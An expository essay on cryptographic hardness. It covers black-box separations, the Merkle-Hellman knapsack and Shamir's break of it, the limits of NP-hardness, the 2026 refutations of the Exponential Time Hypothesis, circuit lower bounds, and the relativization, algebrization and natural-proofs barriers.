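### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out black-box constructions of key agreement, which use a one-way function only through its inputs and outputs. The security proof for such a construction turns any successful attacker into an inverter for the function, without looking inside either of them. The proof would also have to work when the function is the random table, so it would turn Eve into an inverter that needs only polynomially many lookups, which is impossible. Most reductions in cryptography are black-box, according to *Notions of Reducibility between Cryptographic Primitives*. The theorem also rules out black-box constructions of public-key encryption and trapdoor permutations, because either would give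 key agreement.

The theorem limits only how someone could prove that if one-way functions exist, then key agreement is possible. It does not show that one-way functions could exist without key agreement. Most researchers believe that both exist, as Impagliazzo and Rudich point out, and if so the implication is true.

A construction can use the code of a real function. In an identification scheme from the 1980s by Feige, Fiat and Shamir, each person publishes f(x) for a secret x and later gives a zero-knowledge proof that they know x. The proof needs a circuit for f, so the scheme works with any real one-way function but fails with a random table, which has no circuit. Other researchers later showed that no black-box construction could get identity-based encryption, in which an email address can serve as a public key, from the Diffie-Hellman assumption. In 2017, Nico Döttling and Sanjam Garg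 built it from that assumption by using scrambled circuits that contain the code of the underlying cryptography.

Barak describes a similar route to public-key encryption itself. It combines a one-way function with an indistinguishability obfuscator, a tool that rewrites programs so that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell their rewritten versions apart. Bob picks a secret seed, runs a pseudorandom generator on it, and publishes the output y. To send him a bit, Alice writes a program that outputs her bit when its input is a seed for y, and 0 otherwise. She obfuscates the program and sends it to Bob, who runs it on his seed. If y were a random string of the same length, it would almost certainly have no seed. The programs for 0 and 1 would then both output 0 on every input, and Eve couldn't tell their obfuscated versions apart. She can't tell y from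 a random string either, so the scheme is secure. But all the obfuscators proposed by 2017 needed much stronger assumptions than lattice encryption does.

### Structure helps users and attackers

One-way functions seem to be common. Barak says that "you can't throw a rock without hitting a one-way function", because almost any long jumble of simple operations is hard to undo unless it has a special property such as linearity. If a cipher with 10 rounds of scrambling looks weak, its designer can use 1,000 rounds and accept the slower speed.

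Barak counts only two well-studied families of public-key schemes, one that includes RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic curves, and another that uses lattices and codes. Both need problems with a lot of structure. Diffie-Hellman works because (g^a)^b = (g^b)^a, so Alice, who knows a, and Bob, who knows b, can compute the same value. If a random table replaced exponentiation, there would be no reason for their results to match. Encryption based on learning with errors works because the sum of several noisy equations is another noisy equation, which someone who knows the secret can still use to decrypt if the errors are small enough.

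Attackers can use the same regularities. The powers of g repeat with a fixed period, and Shor's quantum algorithm breaks Diffie-Hellman by finding such periods. Barak's 2017 table listed elliptic curves as the only part of the algebraic family without a subexponential classical attack, but an algorithm from Bochum, reported by kjfriedo, ended that exception. The small errors in lattice schemes are also a form of structure. If every problem whose yes and no answers both have short, checkable proofs had an efficient algorithm, all the known lattice schemes would fail. Many candidate one-way functions have no known weakness of this sort.

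Barak also warned that the most practical lattice schemes were the most structured. Last month's quantum algorithm from Anthropic attacks that structure. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that people can no longer consider these structured problems hard for quantum computers, even though the attack is impractical. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a later update in which Aaronson explains that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial in the rank, the number of components in the lattice. The threat to encryption may depend on whether anyone can improve that running time. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, according to a Malwarebytes article that Tsai quotes. But removing the structure doesn't guarantee safety, because Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*,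 found a slightly subexponential algorithm for the unstructured problem in some ranges of parameters.

One objection is that the evidence is the same for both kinds of cryptography, since many people have tried and failed to break each. Barak replies that one-way functions have many unrelated candidates and that almost all of cryptography requires them, whereas nobody has shown that public-key encryption requires learning with errors to be hard. He admits that this judgement is subjective, and that the shortage of public-key schemes may only reflect our ignorance. He imagines a mathematician discovering fast algorithms for factoring and discrete logarithms in December 1977. People might then have decided that public-key encryption had always been too good to be true, and distrusted every later proposal.

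### Public keys from less structure

In *Public-Key Cryptography from Different Assumptions* (2010), Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson tried to build public-key encryption from problems that look more like those behind one-way functions. One of their schemes uses a generator in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. The public key is a wiring diagram showing which inputs feed each output. Bob makes the wiring random except for a hidden group of, say, 30 outputs that together depend on only 10 inputs.

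To send a 1, Alice runs the generator on a random input and sends the result. To send a 0, she sends a random string. Bob looks only at his 30 positions. Ten input bits can produce at most 1,024 of the roughly billion possible patterns there, so he checks whether he sees one of those. A random string passes this test about once in a million times. Eve can't read the message, assuming that she can't detect the hidden group and that the generator's output looks random when the wiring really is random.

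Bob has to list all the patterns, so the hidden group must be small, and Eve can look for it by trying every group of that size. With 1,000 outputs, she has about 2^190 groups of 30 to try. But this search takes only quasi-polynomial time as n grows, so the scheme cannot have the exponential security that Merkle wanted.

Another scheme by Applebaum and colleagues uses random equations modulo 2, some of them wrong, with three variables each. Earlier schemes based on m noisy equations needed an error rate below 1/√m. This one allows a much higher rate. If we set its constants to one, 10,000 variables would mean about 400,000 equations with 16 per cent of them wrong, where the older limit would be 0.16 per cent. Applebaum and colleagues proved that several general types of algorithm, including a powerful family based on semidefinite programming, can't solve these equations.

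They don't claim that their schemes are more secure than existing ones. The schemes are less efficient, and researchers have studied their assumptions much less than factoring. It's also unclear how much the schemes differ from earlier ones. The one with noisy equations resembles earlier encryption based on codes, and even the hidden group has an algebraic description. If each output stands for the sum of its inputs, then 30 sums all drawn from the same 10 inputs must be linearly dependent, so Eve is looking for a short linear dependency, as she would be when attacking a code. Barak wrote in 2017 that he didn't yet know whether the problem was truly combinatorial, or even how to define the question properly.

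## What NP-hardness does and does not give cryptography

If P ≠ NP, every NP-complete problem is hard in the worst case, so these problems seem like an obvious basis for encryption. Diffie and Hellman suggested using them in 1976. In 1978, Merkle and Hellman published a public-key system based on an NP-complete problem, and Adi Shamir broke the system in 1982.

### The Merkle-Hellman knapsack

The system uses the subset-sum problem, which cryptographers call the knapsack problem. Given a list of numbers and a total, the task is to find which numbers add up to that total. Subset sum is NP-complete, but it is trivial for some lists, such as superincreasing ones, in which each number is larger than the sum of all the numbers before it. To solve the problem for such a list, you start with the largest number, work down, and take every number that is no larger than what remains of the total.

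Bob makes his public key by disguising such a list.

1. He picks a superincreasing list, say 1, 3, 5, 11, 22, 45. He also picks a modulus larger than the sum of the list, say 89, and a multiplier, say 37.
2. He multiplies each number by 37 and takes the remainder on division by 89. He publishes the results: 37, 22, 7, 51, 13, 63.
3. Alice encrypts the bits 101101 by adding the first, third, fourth and sixth public numbers: 37 + 7 + 51 + 63 = 158.
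4. Bob multiplies 158 by 77, which undoes the multiplication because 37 × 77 leaves remainder 1 on division by 89. The result leaves remainder 62, the sum of the private numbers in the same four positions.
5. He takes 45, which leaves 17. He skips 22, takes 11 and 5, skips 3 and takes 1, so the bits are 101101.

With six numbers, Eve can try all 64 subsets. Merkle and Hellman suggested a hundred numbers of about 200 bits each, which gives 2^100 subsets.

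Shamir realised that Eve can look for the disguise instead of solving the subset-sum problem. In the example, multiplying any public number a by 77 gives 89k + w, where k is a whole number and w is a small private number. Dividing 77a = 89k + w by 89a gives 77/89 − k/a = w/(89a), so 77/89 is slightly larger than k/a for every public number a. For instance, 77/89 is 0.86517 and 32/37 is 0.86486.

At full size, the smallest private numbers are about 2^100 times smaller than the modulus. For each of the first few public numbers, the ratio is then extremely close to a fraction with that number as its denominator. This would almost never happen by chance for all of them at once. Shamir found ratios with this property in polynomial time, using Hendrik Lenstra's algorithm for integer programming with a fixed number of variables.

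Eve can decrypt without Bob's own modulus and multiplier. In the example, any ratio of multiplier to modulus between 0.86487 and 0.86528 works, such as 109/126. Multiplying the public list by 109 modulo 126 gives 1, 4, 7, 15, 31, 63, which is also superincreasing. The same multiplication turns the ciphertext 158 into 86, which is 63 + 15 + 7 + 1, so Eve recovers the bits 101101.

Merkle and Hellman had also proposed disguising the list several times. Ernest Brickell broke that version in 1984, for lists disguised as many as forty times. Another kind of attack does not depend on how the list was disguised. The density of a list is the number of entries divided by the bit length of the largest. A hundred 200-bit numbers have a density of about one half. At that density there are far fewer subsets than possible totals, so usually only one subset adds up to the target total.

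Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko turned the search for that subset into a lattice problem. Each point of their lattice lists how many times to use each number, followed by a large multiple of the error in the total. The right subset has no error and uses each number once or not at all, so it gives a very short vector. Lagarias and Odlyzko proved that for almost all lists with density below about 0.65, this vector is the shortest nonzero one in the lattice. Later work raised the limit to 0.94. Finding the shortest vector is hard in high dimensions, but lattice-reduction algorithms often find it at low densities.

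P ≠ NP would guarantee only that some subset-sum lists are hard. Bob's weren't among them, and he had little freedom to choose others because he needed a trapdoor. No known efficient attack works on random lists with density near one, but Bob couldn't decrypt with them either. And although a subset-sum solver would break Merkle-Hellman, breaking Merkle-Hellman doesn't solve subset sum in general, so the NP-hardness of subset sum doesn't show that Merkle-Hellman is hard to break.

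### Limits on better reductions

A cryptographer would like a reduction in the other direction, one that turns any efficient inverter for some function f into an efficient solver for SAT, the general satisfiability problem. Then f would be one-way if NP problems are hard in the worst case. Gilles Brassard showed in 1979 that no such reduction can exist for permutations, which map the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves, unless NP = coNP. Few researchers believe that equality, which would mean that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable.

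He supposes that such a reduction exists and that it finds a formula unsatisfiable after querying the inverter. A record of the whole run, including the inverter's answers, is then a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. Anyone can check each answer by applying f to it, and only one answer can be correct because f is a permutation. The same reasoning covers factoring, since every number has only one prime factorisation and anyone can check it.

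The argument fails for other functions, because an output can have many inverses or none. A reduction to an average-case problem must also tolerate an inverter that sometimes fails, so someone trying to pass off a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable could claim that the inverter failed on exactly the questions that mattered.

Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow showed how to catch this kind of cheating when the reduction fixes all its questions in advance and each question follows a known distribution. A checker who knows roughly what fraction of the questions have solutions can run the reduction many times, ask for all the solutions, and reject the proof if there are too few. Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the method to distributions that depend on the formula. Adi Akavia, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Dana Moshkovitz then studied inverting functions in particular and reached a stronger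 conclusion.

| Result | Reduction from SAT | What it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Brassard, 1979 | To inverting a permutation | NP = coNP, and the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its first level |
| Feigenbaum and Fortnow, 1993 | To random instances of SAT, with all questions fixed in advance and each one revealing only the formula's length | The hierarchy collapses to its third level |
| Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2005 | To solving any NP problem on average, with all questions fixed in advance | The hierarchy collapses to its third level |
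| Akavia and colleagues, 2006 | To inverting any efficiently computable function on average, with all questions fixed in advance | coNP ⊆ AM, and the hierarchy collapses to its second level |

AM is the class of problems where a prover can show that the answer is yes by responding to a checker's random questions. Akavia and colleagues also announced a theorem about adaptive reductions, which choose each question after seeing earlier answers, for functions where the number of inverses is easy to determine. They withdrew it in 2010 because of a gap in the proof, and Andrej Bogdanov and Christina Brzuska proved it in 2015. Adaptive reductions remain possible for functions in general, as do reductions that use the inverter's code, like Hirahara's.

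These theorems suggest that factoring and discrete logarithms are not NP-hard, though they don't make any scheme less secure. If neither problem is NP-hard, a mathematician could find fast algorithms for both without making any progress on SAT.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Progress on SAT could threaten every scheme at once. Finding a key is an NP problem, so it can be written as a 3-SAT formula, and even a 3-SAT algorithm that takes more than polynomial time might do damage. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. The strong version, SETH, concerns k-SAT, in which clauses can have up to k variables. Under SETH, for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n).

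Earlier progress on 3-SAT was compatible with ETH because it lowered the base of the running time but left the exponent proportional to n. An algorithm from 1985 took time proportional to about 1.618^n, according to Cook (2026) in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. By August 2026 the record was about 1.307^n, or 2^(0.386n), according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted ETH. Their algorithms solve k-SAT for any fixed k in time 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), up to a factor polynomial in the formula's size, and also count the solutions. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false too. According to Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), OpenAI published a computer-checked Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound.

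### How the algorithms work

Counting a formula's solutions is much easier if the formula splits into separate parts. The total is then the product of the counts for each part, so two parts of 50 variables need about 2 × 2^50 trials instead of 2^100. Hard formulas don't split this way. OpenAI's main algorithm gradually changes the formula until it splits, then works back to the original count.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) illustrates how to count satisfying assignments with polynomials, using the two clauses "x or y" and "y or z". Each clause becomes a polynomial that equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. Multiplying the polynomials and adding up the results over all eight assignments gives 5, the number of assignments that satisfy both clauses.

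Replacing y in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)y + Tz changes the sum to 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only z, so the two clauses share no variables and can be counted separately. There are three ways to satisfy "x or y" and one way to satisfy z, so the sum is 3 × 1 = 3. The sum is linear in T, so its value of 3 and slope of −2 at T = 1 determine its value of 5 at T = 0.

With more variables, the sum is a polynomial of much higher degree, and the algorithm must find its value and many of its derivatives at several values of T. At each value, a tangled formula still doesn't split completely. OpenAI solves this by letting the clauses in one part depend on a few summaries of the other parts, such as how many of their variables are true, and going through every combination of summary values. Smaller parts need more summaries, and using fewer values of T means computing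 more derivatives. The hard part of the proof is keeping the total computation at 2^(o(n)).

According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network of K nodes in which every pair shares a string of bits. Each node has a table that assigns a number to every combination of its strings. The algorithm must multiply the numbers from all the tables and add up the products over all possible strings. It rewrites this sum as sums and differences of simpler ones, merges groups of nodes, and repeats the process on the smaller network. Each extra level of recursion squares the number of nodes the algorithm can handle, which doubles log K, and divides the amount each bit adds to the exponent of the running time by √2. Over many levels, that amount therefore falls by a factor that grows like √log K,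 which produces the square root in the final bound.

Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof. Kintali's algorithm takes time 2^(εn), up to polynomial factors, for any fixed ε > 0, which is enough to refute ETH. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof. They said that the main ideas were their own but that they had used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise them (Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*).

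None of this makes real formulas easier to solve. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm with OpenAI's best bound does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. For formulas with one clause per variable, Anthropic's proved bound beat the best earlier algorithms only at 2^33858 clauses or more. Majdoddin lowered that threshold to about 2^420 clauses, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

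### From a cipher to a formula

If these practical obstacles disappeared and the new bounds applied to ordinary inputs with no hidden constants, any threat to a cipher would depend on how many variables are needed to describe the cipher as a formula.

The usual method is the Tseitin encoding, which Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) set out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. Eve writes the function as a circuit of simple gates and introduces a new variable for each gate's output. For an OR gate with inputs x and y and output z, the clauses "not x or z", "not y or z", and "x or y or not z" force z to have the right value. Other gates work similarly. Eve then adds clauses that fix the circuit's output to the value she wants to invert. Any solution of the formula contains an input that produces that value. A circuit with s gates gives a formula with about s variables, so an algorithm that takes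 time 2^(o(s)) beats trying every key only if s is close to the key length.

AES-128, the most widely used cipher, has a 128-bit key. It applies a fixed scrambling table called the S-box 160 times to the message and 40 times to the key. Joan Boyar and René Peralta found a circuit for the S-box with 32 AND gates, so AES-128 needs about 6,400 of them. (The circuit has even more XOR gates, so counting only AND gates favours Eve.) To match an exhaustive search of the keys, Eve would need an algorithm that solves a formula of 6,400 variables in about 2^128 steps, where the exponent is fifty times smaller than the number of variables.

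The best algorithm before October would have needed about 2^2470 steps on such a formula. With all hidden constants set to one, the better of the new bounds, 2^(n/√(ln n)), gives about 2^2160. This bound applies when the number of clauses is at most a constant times the number of variables. A formula would need about 10^1086 variables for √(ln n) to reach 50.

Even a modest increase in the number of variables cancels the saving. If an n-bit problem becomes a formula with n log n variables, the better of the new bounds gives an exponent of about n√(log n), which is worse than exhaustive search. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the same obstacle affects graph problems whose solution must be connected, because the natural way to express connectedness takes about n log n variables.

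The refutation doesn't help with knapsack problems such as subset sum either, as Computational Complexity points out. The best algorithms for subset sum still take about 2^(n/2) steps. Adding up n numbers of n bits already requires about n² gates, which is too many for the refutation to apply. Writing out the full computation behind an elliptic-curve key would also take far too many gates, so the Bochum algorithm that builds on the refutation uses a method that needs fewer.

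### Assumptions that fell with ETH

The refutation does rule out exponential security for some functions. In the generators from Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson's schemes, each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Each output bit therefore gives a few short clauses on the input bits, and Eve needs no extra variables. Inverting such a function on n bits is a k-SAT problem with n variables, so it takes at most 2^(o(n)) steps. The same bound holds for any function with at most a constant number of gates per input bit.

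*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) extended this to functions that a Turing machine with several tapes can compute in linear time. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The usual translation of a machine that runs for t steps gives t log t variables, which is too many.

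Strassle and Subercaseaux divide the machine's run into t/b stretches of b steps and its tapes into blocks of b cells. They then try all 2^(O(t/b)) possible patterns of movement between blocks. Each pattern gives a problem with O(t) variables, in which a small circuit checks each stretch. The October algorithms can solve these problems directly, and the total time is 2^(O(t/√log t)).

The attack has to use the function's code. Strassle and Subercaseaux note that their result fails if the machine can consult a random oracle, which has no circuit for Eve to translate. Every real cipher has a circuit, so none can avoid this kind of attack completely. But a designer can make the circuit large compared with the key, as it already is in AES.

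### How fast a SAT solver would have to be

A much faster algorithm for 3-SAT would be dangerous. One that took 2^(n^0.55) steps, with no hidden constants, would need about 2^124 steps on the AES formula, slightly fewer than trying every key.

Such an algorithm would contradict the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, nine years before ETH. Brunner and colleagues proved the hypothesis equivalent to the claim that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)). The October algorithms don't refute it, because their exponent is smaller than n only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Brunner and colleagues propose the hypothesis, which is also unproved, as a replacement for ETH. They show that many results that relied on ETH survive with slightly weaker bounds.

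Even refuting this hypothesis wouldn't necessarily threaten every cipher. A function of n bits could have a circuit with n^10 gates. An algorithm that takes 2^√s steps on s variables would then need 2^(n^5) steps to invert it, far more than the 2^n needed to try every input. Computational Complexity notes that subexponential algorithms for all NP problems would require solving 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(o(1))).

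It is unclear how far the new methods can go. Majdoddin proved that algorithms with the same grid structure as Anthropic's can reduce the exponent by a factor of at most about log K, which is far too little to reach n^0.55. He leaves open whether a different way of merging the nodes could do better. Dias and Lima found a limit for the simplest form of OpenAI's algorithm, which scores each clause directly. On most random 3-SAT formulas with more than three clauses per variable, it takes at least 2^(c√n) steps for some c > 0. An algorithm that reached such a limit could still be a serious threat to AES, because the square root of 6,400 is only 80.

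## Why nobody can yet prove that a cryptographic problem is hard

To be certain that AES-128 is secure, a bank would need a proof that, for example, no circuit with fewer than 2^100 gates finds the key from a message block and its encryption more than one time in a million. A proof that P ≠ NP would establish far less, because it would not cover random keys or any fixed key size.

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits with an operation such as AND or XOR. For a fixed key size, a program could contain a huge table of ready-made answers. Circuits are the right model for this case because a circuit must build the table out of gates, so the table counts towards its size. Any efficient algorithm can be turned into circuits of polynomial size, so proving that some NP problem has no such circuits would show that P ≠ NP.

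### The best proved bounds

Most functions need huge circuits. For example, there are 2^1,048,576 ways to assign a yes or no to every 20-bit string. Each gate in a circuit applies one of 16 operations to two earlier signals, so there are fewer than 2^1,013,000 circuits with 30,000 gates. Almost every function of 20 bits therefore needs more than 30,000 gates.

This argument doesn't identify a single hard function. For functions that an efficient algorithm can compute, the best proved lower bound is about 4n gates, which is 80 when n is 20. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) points out that even among functions in NP, nobody can name one that provably needs 10n gates.

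The main technique is gate elimination. Fixing one input of a circuit makes some gates unnecessary. For example, an AND gate with an input of 0 always outputs 0, and an XOR gate with an input of 0 just copies its other input. Suppose that, for some function, fixing an input can always remove at least three gates and leave a similar function with one fewer input. Then any circuit that computes the function on n inputs has at least about 3n gates.

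The best proven lower bound on circuit size for a function in P was 2.5n in 1977, 3n in 1984 and 3.1n in 2022. Mishra and Santhanam raised it to 4n − O(log n) this November, according to Yianni and Allahyar (2026), *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT*. That paper raises the bound for 3-SAT, in one standard encoding, from n − 1 to about 17n/7, where n is the length of the formula in bits.

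These bounds are far too small for cryptography. A circuit that recovers an AES-128 key from a message block and its encryption has 256 input bits, so a 4n bound would come to about 1,000 gates. AES needs about 6,400 AND gates, so the bound wouldn't show that breaking AES is harder than using it. The bounds also concern the worst case, so they don't rule out a smaller circuit that fails on one input in a trillion, which would still be an excellent attack.

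Much stronger bounds exist for restricted circuits. Rao (2026) proved that circuits without NOT gates need exp(Ω(√n)) gates to decide whether a bipartite graph with n vertices has a perfect matching, a set of edges that includes each vertex exactly once. But polynomially many gates are enough when NOT gates are allowed, because matching has an efficient algorithm. Attackers can use NOT gates, so a bound for circuits without them doesn't show that a problem is hard to attack.

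### Relativization

Diagonalization is one of the oldest ways to prove that a problem is hard. To show that some problems take more than n² steps, you can define a program that takes the code of any other program, runs that program on its own code for n² steps, and gives the opposite answer. No program that always finishes within n² steps can match it on every input. The proof only runs the other programs, so it still works if every program may consult the same oracle, the imaginary one-step subroutine from earlier sections. A proof relativizes if it still works with any oracle.

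In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that no relativizing proof can settle whether P = NP. They found one oracle that makes the two classes equal and another that makes them different.

The first oracle, A, solves any problem that an algorithm could solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Such an algorithm can try every possible solution to an NP problem in turn, reusing the same memory, and can compute A's answers itself. So A can solve in one step any problem that is in NP with A's help, which means P = NP relative to A.

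The second oracle, B, is a set of strings, and an algorithm can query it to check whether a given string is in the set. The problem is to decide whether B contains any string of length n. This is in NP relative to B, because one query is enough to verify such a string. Baker, Gill and Solovay built B so that every efficient algorithm gets the problem wrong for some n.

1. They take the first algorithm on a list of all the efficient ones, and a length n so large that the algorithm has no time to ask about all 2^n strings.
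2. They run it and answer no whenever it asks about a string of length n.
3. If it concludes that B has no string of that length, they add one that it didn't ask about. If it concludes that B has one, they add none.
4. They go on to the next algorithm, with a length greater than that of any string in an earlier question.

A relativizing proof that P ≠ NP would also hold relative to the oracle A, where P = NP, so no such proof can exist. The oracle B rules out a relativizing proof that P = NP in the same way, because P ≠ NP relative to B.

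### Algebrization

Around 1990, researchers overcame this barrier by turning formulas into polynomials. The formula "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, which gives the right value when x and y are 0 or 1 but can also be evaluated at other numbers, such as x = 2 and y = 3, where it equals −1. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at relatively few points, so a checker can catch a false claim about a formula by testing it at random points. This method led to the theorem IP = PSPACE, which implies that an untrusted prover can convince an efficient checker of the answer to any problem solvable with polynomial memory. The theorem fails for some oracles, because an oracle has no formula to turn into a polynomial.

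Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed in *Algebrization* (2008) that this method has limits too. They let some algorithms evaluate the missing polynomial, which has low degree and agrees with the oracle on strings of 0s and 1s. A proof that P ≠ NP algebrizes if it still works when NP algorithms can use this polynomial and P algorithms can use only the oracle.

No such proof can exist, because it would fail with oracle A. Each value of the simplest polynomial for A is a sum of 2^n terms, which an algorithm can add up one at a time in polynomial memory. A can therefore compute anything that an NP algorithm gets from the polynomial.

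Proofs that P = NP face a similar obstacle. Suppose an algorithm has evaluated the polynomial at fewer than 2^n points and found 0 every time. Some low-degree polynomial is still 0 at all those points and at every string of 0s and 1s except one, where it is 1. The algorithm therefore can't distinguish an empty oracle from one that contains only that string.

### Natural proofs

The natural proofs barrier comes from cryptography itself. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that the known proofs of strong circuit bounds had the same form. Each proof uses some property that the target function has and that no function with small circuits has. Razborov and Rudich called such a property natural if it is

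- constructive, meaning that an algorithm can test for it in time polynomial in 2^n, the length of the full table of the function's values, and
- large, meaning that at least a fraction 2^(−O(n)) of all functions on n bits have it.

The parity function, which outputs 1 when its input has an odd number of 1s, is an example. If a function has small circuits of constant depth, then for large n some way of fixing all but √n of its inputs makes it constant. Parity never becomes constant while any input is free. The property here is that no way of fixing all but √n inputs makes the function constant. It is constructive because an algorithm can try all of the at most 3^n ways to fix inputs. It is large because a random function still has 2^(√n) random values after the fixing, and these almost never all agree.

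A natural proof that a function has no polynomial-size circuits would need a property that no function with such circuits has. Razborov and Rudich showed that this property could be used to break pseudorandom functions. These are easy to compute with a secret key, but an efficient attacker without the key can't tell them from random functions.

1. For every key, a pseudorandom function has circuits of polynomial size, so it never has the property.
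2. A truly random function has the property with probability at least 2^(−O(n)).
3. An attacker can therefore ask for all 2^n values of an unknown function and test for the property. If the function has it, the function isn't pseudorandom.

The attack takes 2^(O(n)) steps, so it succeeds only if the pseudorandom function can be broken in that many steps. The key can be much longer than the input, which makes the function harder to break. Suppose that breaking a k-bit key takes 2^(k^ε) steps, with ε = 1/10. A key of n^20 bits then takes 2^(n²) steps to break, and the circuits are still polynomial in n. If pseudorandom functions this strong exist, then no property of this kind exists.

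If cryptography is as strong as people hope, then a certain class of proofs can't show that it is. *Nonconstructive Proof Techniques* (Arora and Tourlakis, 2002) summarises the result as "more or less" this: if P ≠ NP, no proof in this class can establish it. Strictly, the argument assumes that strong pseudorandom functions exist, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

Viola (2009) notes in *Natural Proofs* that, without any unproven assumption, we can rule out a natural proof that computing discrete logarithms takes exponential time. If such a proof existed, cryptographers could use discrete logarithms to build a strong pseudorandom function. The property used in the proof would break that function, which would give an algorithm for discrete logarithms faster than the proof allows.

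The refutation of ETH does not remove this barrier, because the argument works for any ε above zero. Even an attack that broke every k-bit key in 2^(√k) steps might not remove it. That attack would find a 128-bit key in about 2,500 steps, but would still need 2^(n²) steps to find a key of n^4 bits. The October algorithms for 3-SAT are much slower than this.

Brunner and colleagues discuss possible replacements for their Satisfiability Hypothesis if it were refuted too. One candidate is the assumption that satisfiability for formulas of length L takes more than 2^(L^α) steps for some α above zero. Refuting that assumption would remove the barrier, but only because no pseudorandom function would be strong enough to sustain it.

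### One algorithm is enough

To prove that factoring is hard, a mathematician has to show that no possible algorithm can do it quickly, whereas a single fast algorithm would refute the assumption. An attacker could use that algorithm without a proof that it is fast. People already factor numbers with the number field sieve, although nobody has fully proved the usual estimate of its running time.

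The barriers hardly restrict the search for algorithms. The natural proofs barrier applies only to proofs of lower bounds. Relativization and algebrization rule out some ways of proving P = NP, such as giving an algorithm that finds solutions only by testing candidates. But an algorithm for a particular problem can use the details of that problem. The October algorithms use the fact that each clause contains only a few variables, and factoring algorithms use the arithmetic of whole numbers.

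This autumn, ETH and its strong version were refuted together, yet *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that nobody has proved a superlinear circuit bound for any function in NP. Current methods can't show that any problem in NP needs even 10n gates, including the NP-complete ones that most researchers believe are extremely hard. The lack of a proof that factoring is hard is therefore very weak evidence that it is easy.

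### Getting past the barriers

A superhuman mathematician might also find proofs of hardness. The barriers limit only certain methods, and the proofs of some theorems have already avoided them. Diagonalization uses one specially built function, so it doesn't need a property that many functions share. Researchers combined it with polynomials to prove that PP, a class of problems about whether most candidate solutions are valid, does not have linear-size circuits. This proof avoided both the relativization and natural proofs barriers, which led Aaronson and Wigderson to look for a third.

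Relaxing the largeness condition can help too. *Almost-natural proofs* (2008) showed that suitable properties exist if slightly fewer functions need to have them. A random function would then have such a property so rarely that testing for it wouldn't distinguish a pseudorandom function from a random one.

In 2010 Ryan Williams got past all three barriers with a method that turns algorithms into lower bounds. His theorem concerns NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time. If all these problems had small circuits, their exponentially long solutions could be described by small circuits too. An algorithm could guess such a description and check it with a solver for circuit satisfiability. If the solver were even slightly faster than exhaustive search, the procedure would be faster than diagonalization allows. Williams found such a solver for circuits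 of constant depth whose gates can also count modulo a fixed number, so some NEXP problems don't have small circuits of that kind.

The refutation of ETH led to another such bound. OpenAI's algorithm takes 2^(O(s/√log s)) steps to decide whether a circuit with s gates ever outputs 1. This beats exhaustive search over n inputs when s is below a small multiple of n√log n. As Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*, some problem solvable in exponential time with an oracle for NP therefore needs Ω(n√log n) gates. It was the first superlinear bound for that class, and a bound of n log n is still unproven. Functions this slow to compute are useless as ciphers, because honest users have to compute them too.

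Chukhin and colleagues also proved that at least one of two much stronger statements is true, but not which one. The first is that some problem whose solutions can be checked in time 2^(O(n)) needs circuits of nearly the maximum size, 2^n/(2n). This would imply that for every k, some problem in NP needs more than n^k gates. The second is a version of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

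AI has also proved hardness results directly. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, describes 372 results that OpenAI released on October 6, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to satisfy even 1 per cent of certain equations when some assignment satisfies 99 per cent of them. Because the proof is a reduction, it establishes hardness only if P ≠ NP.

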